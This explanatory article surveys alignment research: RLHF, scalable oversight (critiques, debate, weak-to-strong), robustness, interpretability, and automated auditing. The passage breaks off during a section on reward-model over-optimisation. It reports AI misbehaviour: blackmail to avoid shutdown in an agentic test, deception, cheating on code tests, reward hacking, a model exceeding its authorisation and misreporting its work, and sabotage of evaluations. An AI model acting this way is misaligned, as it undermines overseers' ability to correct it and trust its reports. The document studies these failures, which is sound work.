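# How alignment research is divided between oversight, adversarial robustness and interpretability

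## What are these three kinds of research, and who said two of them were neglected?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely heavily on training with human judgements. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Some of the work models now do is hard for people to check, so researchers also build AI systems that help with the judging. This research is called scalable oversight.

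The other two fields are adversarial robustness and interpretability. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Interpretability research explains or predicts a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In August 2022, OpenAI published an alignment plan that relied on human feedback and AI assistance. In the same post, OpenAI conceded that the plan put too little emphasis on robustness and interpretability, and that it had underinvested in both.

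### Training on human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The resulting model then produced four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each recording which of two answers the contractor ranked higher.

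From these verdicts the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Write r(x, a) for its score on the answer a that the contractor preferred for prompt x, and r(x, b) for its score on the answer b that the contractor ranked lower. Training minimises, on average over all pairs,

−log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

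The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the difference is 0, contractors are predicted to split evenly between the two answers. If it is 1, the predicted chance that they prefer a is about 73%, and if it is 3, about 95%.

The last step is the policy update, "policy" being the technical word for the model in training. The policy answers new prompts with no person looking on, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is

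r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the imitating model gave it. The second term is a charge for drifting away from that earlier model, and β sets how heavy the charge is. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit over-optimisation: training so hard against an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score rises. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the improved policy, train a new reward model and go round again.

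The policy is trained on an imperfect score, because the score estimates the preferences of contractors who agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. In a side experiment, reward models matched the preferences of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

### Help for the evaluator

An evaluator is whatever judges the trained model's outputs: a person, a reward model, an AI judge, or a person with an AI assistant. RLHF assumes that the people whose judgments it relies on understand what they are judging. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's alignment work, said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) that this assumption would keep RLHF from scaling. He argued that once AI systems do difficult work in bulk, people cannot review all of it and will miss important bugs in what they do review.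 He defined scalable oversight as a set of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate work on difficult tasks.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed building up this assistance in stages, a method they called recursive reward modelling. The user trains a simple agent with ordinary feedback, that agent helps the user evaluate a more capable one, and so on. Their example is an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and grading whole novels is slow and expensive, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the user grades the book using their reports. The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues noted that it might fail because nothing constrains how the writing agent handles an aspect of the book that no assistant examines, and they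 left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point where the argument stops, not everything there is to know about both places. In an idealised version of the game, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger than the class of problems whose solutions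 the judge could check alone. With real judges, the proposal depends on its central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues said was an empirical question. The claim may hold only for some judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate, but that no version with several AI judges produced a significant gain.

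### Adversarial robustness, in three senses

Machine-learning systems fail on inputs that differ from their training data in ways that matter to the system. People cannot always guess which inputs those are, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a primer on the subject. An adversary can search for them. In the version that researchers have studied most, the attacker alters an image x by a small amount δ, no larger than a limit ε, and looks for the alteration that does the most damage:

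maximise loss(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Ordinary testing measures the average loss on typical inputs. Robustness concerns the maximum loss, which can be very high even when the average is low. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) urged the field to look beyond small alterations to inputs. A malicious program only has to evade the detector, whether or not it resembles a harmless program, and someone trying to get past a copyright filter can rotate the image.

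Writers on alignment use "robustness" to mean at least three things, which causes a good deal of confusion. The most familiar is a deployed model's ability to withstand attacks by people using it, such as a request worded to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse (a "jailbreak"). Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, argued in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) that this kind of robustness is necessary, though not sufficient, for safe deployment wherever adversaries are present.

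Robustness can also mean that an evaluator withstands the model it trains. This matters even when nobody is hostile. Suppose a reward model gives slightly too much credit to answers that sound confident. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the score, so the policy drifts towards sounding confident whether or not it is right. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well with the evaluator without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues compared such flaws to adversarial examples, the inputs that attackers craft to fool a classifier, and concluded that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness too. The comparison is slightly inexact because, as Leike and colleagues had observed, an agent has to bring about the reward model's inputs through its own actions, whereas the attacker in most laboratory studies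 can choose any input. Still, training constantly pushes the agent towards high scores. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI's researchers distinguished the "main" system, which acts in the world, from the "helper" systems that train or check it, and were more worried about weaknesses in the helpers.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) uses "robustness" to mean an activity, the automated search for problematic behaviour, such as having one AI system look for inputs on which another misbehaves. A developer could run many such searches and still train against a fragile reward model. The searches help with the other two aims if somebody acts on the results. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had suggested doing this by training agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model, having the user review what they find, and adding those cases to the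 feedback data.

### Interpretability and its basic tools

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or fragment of a word. No engineer decided what these numbers should stand for. Leike and colleagues used "interpretability" broadly, to mean roughly the ability to explain something in terms a person can understand, and described most deep networks as black boxes. In alignment, the word usually means, more narrowly, explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch, tries to recover the algorithms that a network has learned. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to reverse engineering and ranks it as probably the most widely respected direction in alignment, so if it is neglected, low regard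 is not the reason.

Ouyang and colleagues lacked such tools when they evaluated InstructGPT. They wanted the model to be honest, which means that what it asserts matches what it believes. They could not infer the beliefs of "a big black box", so they measured truthfulness instead, which only requires comparing the model's statements with the facts.

One way to look inside a model is with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects the activations h on statements known to be true or false, then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe also works on statements it has not seen, the activations carry information about truth, or at least about something that correlates with truth in the examples. This test does not show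 whether the model uses that information.

Steering gets closer to answering it, because the researcher intervenes. She takes a direction v in the activations, for example the average activations on rude text minus the average on polite text. As the model runs, she replaces its activations h with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the direction. If the answers get ruder as α grows, the direction has some causal influence on behaviour. Steering can also be used to suppress a behaviour without retraining the model.

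With probes and with most steering, the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such choice. It is a second network, trained to rewrite h as a much longer list of features f, almost all of them zero at any one time, and then to rebuild h from that list. In a common form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises having many features active at once. Researchers then read the passages on which a given feature is active and try to name it: legal language, say, or flattery. Nothing in the method guarantees that a feature will have a sensible name, or that the information lost in rebuilding was unimportant.

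Interpretability tools are more closely connected to feedback-based training than the division into fields suggests. Leike and colleagues listed interpreting an agent's internals among the ways one agent might help evaluate the next. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the success of recursive reward modelling depends partly on how well people can use transparency tools to prevent deceptive behaviour in both the reward model and the agent.

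### OpenAI's post of 24 August 2022

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described the core of the approach as engineering a training signal that stays aligned with human intent as AI systems become very capable. They meant to push existing ideas as far as possible and document where those ideas fail. The approach had three pillars.

The first was training on human feedback, with InstructGPT as the evidence. People preferred its answers to those of a model a hundred times larger, and the fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computing needed for GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Leike, Schulman and Wu acknowledged that InstructGPT still sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, was not always truthful and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks. They did not expect RLHF to be enough for artificial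 general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but they thought it worth perfecting because the more scalable proposals build on it.

The second pillar was training models to assist human evaluation, mainly through recursive reward modelling. OpenAI said it was concerned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. It had already trained one model to summarise books chapter by chapter, so that people could judge a summary without having read the book, and another to browse the web and supply quotations for checking facts. A third model criticised its own summaries. People who saw its criticisms found 50% more flaws on average, and the criticisms still helped when the summaries were written by people OpenAI had asked to make them plausible but wrong.

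The third pillar explains the other two. Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no solution to alignment that would scale indefinitely, and thought one would be very hard to find. They therefore chose a goal that was, in a sense, more modest. They wanted to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and have it work on the remaining problems. Human researchers would gradually shift from producing research to reviewing it. This plan assumes that reviewing alignment research is substantially easier than doing it. Recursive reward modelling relies on the same assumption, applied here to a harder subject. The plan also assumes that the system can be fairly narrow, needing human-level ability only in the relevant domains and no unrestricted internet access. Language models seemed suitable because they do not pursue goals of their own "out of the box" and already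 contain a lot of information about human values.

Neither robustness nor interpretability is one of the post's pillars, and the first of its five listed limitations is that the path "underemphasizes the importance of robustness and interpretability research". Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that OpenAI was "currently underinvested" in both. They gave no figures for staff or computing and didn't say how much would have been enough. In the next sentence they invited people with the right background to apply for a job, so the admission was also a recruiting notice and perhaps shouldn't be read too precisely.

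The idea was not new to Schulman or Leike, though. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Schulman had co-written with Hendrycks the year before, called for adversarially robust reward functions. Leike was first author of the 2018 paper, which described the gaming of reward models as possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach and listed interpretability among five ways to establish trust in a trained agent. The neglect of interpretability also has a simple institutional explanation. Chris Olah had led that work at OpenAI before he left to co-found Anthropic, a rival developer, and most of it stopped after the split.

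The next limitation, which relates to the same gap, is that using AI assistance for evaluation can "scale up or amplify" even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant. The post does not explain how, but one plausible route starts with an assistant that checks code and overlooks one class of bug. The human evaluator relies on the assistant and approves code containing that bug, so the reward model learns that such code is good, and the next model writes more of it. If that model then becomes the next assistant, it has learned to approve the bugs it should catch. A person working alone might make the same mistake occasionally, but the assistant makes it in every evaluation it takes part in. Finding such a flaw before training amplifies it is a task for robustness research. Interpretability might also reveal the flaw inside the model, if the tools were good enough.

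The other three limitations question the strategy more broadly:

- Aligning AGI probably involves very different problems from aligning today's systems. The authors expected a fairly continuous transition, but a sharp break would make most lessons from models like InstructGPT less useful.
- The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal. They held that a good signal would be necessary all the same.
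- The least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it is not properly aligned, in which case it would be little help with aligning anything else.

The last of these looks the most serious, since it would remove the plan's third pillar. Filan pressed Leike on it a year later, arguing that a system sounds dangerous already if it is creative, plans ahead and understands misalignment well enough to do research on it. Leike called this an empirical question. He said researchers can measure how good a model is at deception, or at copying itself out of its developer's control, and compare that with how useful it is for research. He added that much of the research divides into small, well-defined tasks, which a system can do without pursuing long-run goals. Filan was not fully persuaded, since deciding which experiment to run next seems to require an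 understanding of the research as a whole.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about AI risk, also disagreed with the approach, which they saw as a form of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Writing on their behalf, their colleague Rob Bensinger still welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish a plan at all and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. The post is now out of date, because by July 2023 OpenAI had included automated search for failures and automated interpretability in its plan, and the large developers' positions have changed further since.

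### What "underinvested" could mean

The admission contains two complaints. "Underemphasizes" is about the plan, and "underinvested" is about resources, which could be people or computing. A company might fall short on the plan, people or computing without falling short on the other two.

The job advertisement suggests that OpenAI meant too few people. Measuring computing instead can give a different picture. InstructGPT took under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, but its 20,000 hours of feedback amount to around ten years of full-time work for one person, not counting the researchers' time. Weight in the plan is harder to measure than people or computing. A laboratory could give a large interpretability team plenty of computing, but the team would still have little weight in the plan if its findings never changed how a model was trained or whether it was released.

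In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers judged that adversarial robustness was not neglected in machine learning as a whole, because it had received a great deal of attention, though progress had been modest. People in AI safety, meanwhile, had often assumed that the problem would go away as systems became more capable. The researchers considered fault-tolerant alignment highly neglected, meaning methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved are open to attack. On that view, a developer that hired more specialists to defend image classifiers would spend more on robustness but leave its reward models about as vulnerable as before.

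## How well has training and evaluation with human and AI feedback worked?

Whether to move researchers out of oversight depends partly on how well oversight research has worked so far. Early work produced large gains at low cost. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of good answers, so careful prompting alone could capture part of the benefit. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

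The training also caused problems, some of which took a while to notice. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including ones for reading comprehension and translation, though mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in recovered most of the loss. Some customers also found its answers much less creative, which OpenAI had not realised from the benchmarks.

This is weak evidence about work that people struggle to check. OpenAI pointed out in 2022 that most of the tasks on its commercial service were not very hard for people to supervise, and that its models were not smarter than people. The later experiments on critiques, debate and weak supervision were attempts to find out what happens when those conditions don't hold.

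### Critiques

The 50% increase in flaws found that OpenAI cited in its 2022 plan comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and on most tasks they were also better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. Encouragingly, this suggests that the assistant might improve along with the model it checks. But Saunders and colleagues also found that even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they did not put into their critiques. For example, a model might rate an answer as bad without pointing to anything that a human evaluator could verify.

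Finding more flaws also doesn't guarantee the right verdict, since some of the flaws may be imaginary. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested a critic that OpenAI had trained to review code. To create a set of known bugs, contractors inserted subtle errors into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of human contractors 63% of the time, but the critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

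The most practical result was that the critic found hundreds of errors in OpenAI's ChatGPT training examples that human reviewers had rated as flawless, and most of them weren't even code. Without the critic, the next model would have learned these errors as if they were correct.

### Debate

Early debate experiments were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people write arguments and rebuttals for the right answer and a wrong answer to each question about a long passage. Judges who saw the arguments were no more accurate than judges who did not.

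*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result on similar questions. Two human debaters could read the story and quoted from it as they argued. The judges, who could not read it, chose the right answer 84% of the time. When they instead questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they chose correctly 74% of the time.

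In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for those who had no help and could not see the story. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is consistent with the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood.

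All of these judges lacked information, but not necessarily ability. A debater can help a judge who lacks information by quoting the passage that settles the matter, but a quotation won't help a judge who has read everything and still can't follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested both situations, with weaker models judging stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding and logic. Debate worked better than the single unreliable expert on all of these tasks. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results elsewhere were mixed.

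The 2026 finding that debate improves human judgements but not those of weaker AI judges fits this pattern fairly well. This is a problem for using debate in training, which requires far more judgements than people can supply, so AI judges would have to provide most of them.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

No one can yet directly test how well people would supervise systems much more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, studied a substitute in which a small model supervises a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained the large model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers.

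Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model reaches 90% when trained on correct answers, and the student trained on the weak labels reaches 78%. The gap is 30 points and the student recovers 18 of them, so the PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor were right 88% of the time, one extra point of student accuracy would add 0.5 to the PGR.

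Students usually outperformed their supervisors, although a perfect imitator would have learned the supervisors' mistakes too. This is probably because the large model had already learned much about the task in its original training, and the weak labels mostly showed it which task the researchers wanted. Burns and colleagues used this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when it differs from the weak label. On language tasks with the widest gap between supervisor and student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

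The method did much worse at reward modelling, where the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Simple training on the weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap. RLHF depends on this task, so the headline result for language tasks probably overstates how much the method could help in a real training run.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their substitute differs from the real problem. A future model trained on a vast amount of human writing may be very good at predicting human errors, and may therefore copy them more readily than the large models in the experiment copied the errors of small ones. The large models' original training text also included examples of people doing similar tasks, whereas nobody has written down examples of superhuman work.

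*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) trained models without a supervisor. Its method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. This matched training on correct labels at checking school mathematics and judging whether statements are true. A reward model built in the same way for a Claude assistant outperformed one trained on human labels. The method fails when the concept researchers want is not already natural to the model. For example, searching for consistent labels will not reveal that someone happens to prefer poems that mention the sun. The same limit could matter for human values, to the extent that they are arbitrary to the model.

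### Automated auditing and Leike's case for optimism

The experiments so far measured accuracy on questions with known answers. Developers also need to know how a finished model behaves when it works on its own for hours with access to email or a company's files. By early 2025, models were behaving badly. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, recalls that OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to cheating on the tests meant to check its code. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 reached record deception rates, most of which Anthropic reduced before release. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, but in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), published in January, he wrote that the memo had not aged well.

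His main evidence comes from automated auditing, which uses three models:

1. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or a system that will be shut down unless it lets people come to harm.
2. The auditor plays out the scenario with the target, the model under examination, and tries to get it to misbehave.
3. A separate judge model reads the transcript and rates how badly the target behaved.

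Unlike a fixed list of test questions, the auditor can follow up. If the target hesitates, the auditor can change the story or apply more pressure, and it can do this in far more conversations than people have time to write. Anthropic released a tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. Its auditor invents the users, the documents and the results of any software that the target tries to run. In Petri's tests, several models tried to report harmless "wrongdoing", such as a company putting sugar in its sweets, which suggests that they were responding to the story's narrative pattern more than to any harm in it.

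Leike considers auditing the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Claude Opus 4 (May), and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved, and he rated GPT-5.2 about level with Opus 4.5. He cites fixed tests and users' impressions as further evidence of improvement, and thinks models' awareness of being tested explains only a small part of the gain at Anthropic.

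The trend was less surprising than how little it took to fix one of the worst problems. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed models in fictional companies where misconduct would serve their goals or save them from replacement. In one scenario, a model handling a firm's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Anthropic responded by adding some examples of good behaviour for the model to imitate, some prompts for reinforcement learning, and some synthetic data for the reward model. According to Leike, agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

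If simple training data can do that, feedback-based training is still a highly productive area, and researchers who leave it for another field give up valuable progress. But Anthropic aimed the data at a problem it had already found and could describe, so the result is better evidence about fixing known faults than about fixing faults no auditor has thought to look for. Further training could also easily reverse such improvements. Leike notes that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart.

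There is also some evidence on the third pillar of OpenAI's 2022 plan, using AI systems for alignment research. Leike reports that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of its transcript reading. Around the release of Opus 4.5, managers of alignment teams said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. This is a rough measure from people who like the product, but it expresses the value of the assistance in researchers, the unit that matters for this question.

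### Tasks without clear right answers

In the same essay, Leike admits that Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult work that has no clear right answer, and made little progress. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques built on reasoning have nothing to improve. It is hard to know whether the same is true of the fuzzy tasks that matter most, because those have no labels.

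Leike thinks developers can automate alignment research despite the apparently serious problem that it is itself a hard fuzzy task. He argues that much of the research has measurable goals, and that choices requiring taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. A model with poor taste could try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments. As in OpenAI's 2022 plan, the aim is only to build an automated alignment researcher, whose work people could still understand because it is in their own field.

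The argument about time is the weakest part of this. An hour spent choosing the question can determine whether the next thousand hours of engineering are useful. If a model chose a plausible but bad question, the team would get a lot of competent work on the wrong problem, and fast engineering would do little to reveal the mistake.

People outside Anthropic disagree more about what the progress implies than about whether it happened. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso said he had quit his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told the same publication that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that less effort had gone into developing them than he had hoped.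 If he is right, oversight may also be short of researchers, and moving people from it to robustness or interpretability would ease the shortage there but worsen the one in oversight.

Greenblatt, Leike and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, agree that the largest gap in the evidence is that it comes from models that are not superhuman across the board and whose output people can still read. Leike describes this as doing alignment "on easy mode". Once people can no longer understand a model's actions, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

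### GPT-6.1 Astra

The trend that Leike described continued unevenly at OpenAI. On 3 September 2026 the company introduced GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. It based this claim partly on a new test modelled on a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 0% for the new model and 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

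Six days later, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical account of the model's safety testing, to caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, bore this out. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it fell short in staying within the scope of its authorisation and in telling the user what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. It also sometimes turned to outside tools or services when doing so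 could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Jain described a trade-off that may help explain the regression. Users dislike "laziness", the tendency of a model to stop when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. But an obstacle and a boundary can look alike. A missing password might be a nuisance that the user wants solved or a sign that the model should not be there. Training that rewards persistence can therefore teach a model to bypass both, unless the training signal reliably distinguishes them. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

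OpenAI's evaluations caught the problem before release, which counts in their favour. But the episode also suggests that alignment training does not yet work dependably, because a model that had scored perfectly on a closely related test was followed within weeks by one that the company would not ship.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. A day after the launch, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which presents alignment as one layer of protection alongside sandboxing, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous outputs. A company that fully trusted its training signal would need the other layers less, although any cautious developer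 would probably want them anyway.

The new system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Dishonest reporting was one of the two faults that made GPT-6.1 fail, so OpenAI seems to have fixed it only in part. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that flat scores mean alignment is falling behind, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. That may be right, but by this reasoning only rising scores could show that alignment is keeping up, and a sceptic could discount those too.

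### Do automated evaluators share errors?

A reader's comment on Leike's essay raises a problem that better average scores would not solve. Human science can work even if some researchers have poor judgement, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Much of that correction disappears if copies of one model, or a few closely related models, both do and check the research.

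Suppose a judge model misses 20% of the transcripts in which a target misbehaves. If a second judge also misses 20% and its errors are independent, the pair misses only 4%. If both judges fail on the same transcripts, the pair still misses 20%, and the second verdict raises confidence without providing new information. Leike suggests repeating an experiment many times, which averages out random error but leaves any error that the model makes every time.

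In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike, so choosing a judge from another developer may help less as models improve. In the same study, weak-to-strong training gained more when the supervisor and student models had different knowledge, which suggests that diversity among models helps in training as well as in evaluation.

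The comment also argues that fuzzy judgement is spread throughout a model's work, so no one can check it in one place. A model writing ordinary research code makes dozens of small choices about what to plot, which cases to drop and which patterns to mention. Any of these choices could reflect the shared error, and people cannot review them all. OpenAI raises a related concern about deliberate sabotage in the GPT-6.2 system card. As quoted by Mowshowitz, the card describes how a model might alter evaluation results or mislead researchers about experiments, in contributions that look like ordinary work. If these contributions got past both automated checks and human review, they could weaken the safety measures for later models.

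Human evaluators share errors too. InstructGPT's contractors presumably had blind spots in common, and the critic that OpenAI trained in 2024 found mistakes that they and their successors had missed. Shared errors are therefore a reason to add some checks that fail for different reasons than the judge does, rather than to go back to unaided people. They are also a reason to count a hundred transcripts approved by one model as fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

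## Why would AI evaluators need to withstand attack by the model they train?

An error that two AI judges share would do limited harm if the models they judge ran into it only by chance. Training makes these encounters much more frequent, which is the main reason to think that oversight depends on robustness research. The argument takes three steps:

1. An evaluator's score, R, differs from true quality, R*, on some outputs.
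2. Training makes outputs with a high R more likely.
3. Some outputs have a high R only because the evaluator overrates them, so training finds these too, as an attacker looking for the evaluator's mistakes would.

The notation comes from Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, where R might represent which answers fallible people judge to be correct, and R* which answers are correct. The hardest case it describes is a model that can predict the difference R − R*, like a student who knows which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher will accept. But the argument holds even if the model doesn't understand its evaluator, as the earlier example of confident-sounding answers showed.

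Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss errors that a model can exploit. Suppose an evaluator greatly overrates one answer in a thousand and is right about all the others, so it is 99.9% accurate on a random sample. A model then writes 1,000 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 is overrated, in which case the model keeps an overrated answer. *EvoRS* (2026) likewise notes that, in training, accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not show that a reward stays informative as the policy changes.

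Some errors are much easier to exploit than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an AI judge's score as a sum:

score = R* + B + ε,

where B stands for biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and ε for random noise. A policy cannot learn to produce noise, because nothing about an answer predicts it. It can learn to write long and flattering answers. On this account, reward hacking occurs when training pressure builds up on B while R* stalls or falls.

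According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an evaluator that consistently rejects good answers mostly delays learning, while one that accepts bad answers in an exploitable pattern can leave training stuck at a mediocre level or make it collapse. Some AI judges have even rewarded answers that consisted only of punctuation.

### Measuring over-optimisation

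OpenAI's researchers knew about over-optimisation when they trained InstructGPT, but measuring it would have taken a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the resulting labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The paper appeared about two months after the alignment plan that Schulman had co-written.

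Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the proxy's highest-scoring one is kept, with no further training of the policy. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the new policy's answers. This log ratio is the drift term that InstructGPT's training penalised. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed, and for best-of-n it is given exactly by KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. They worked with the square root of the KL divergence, which they called d.

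As d increased, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two simple curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R*(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R*(d) = d(α − β log d)

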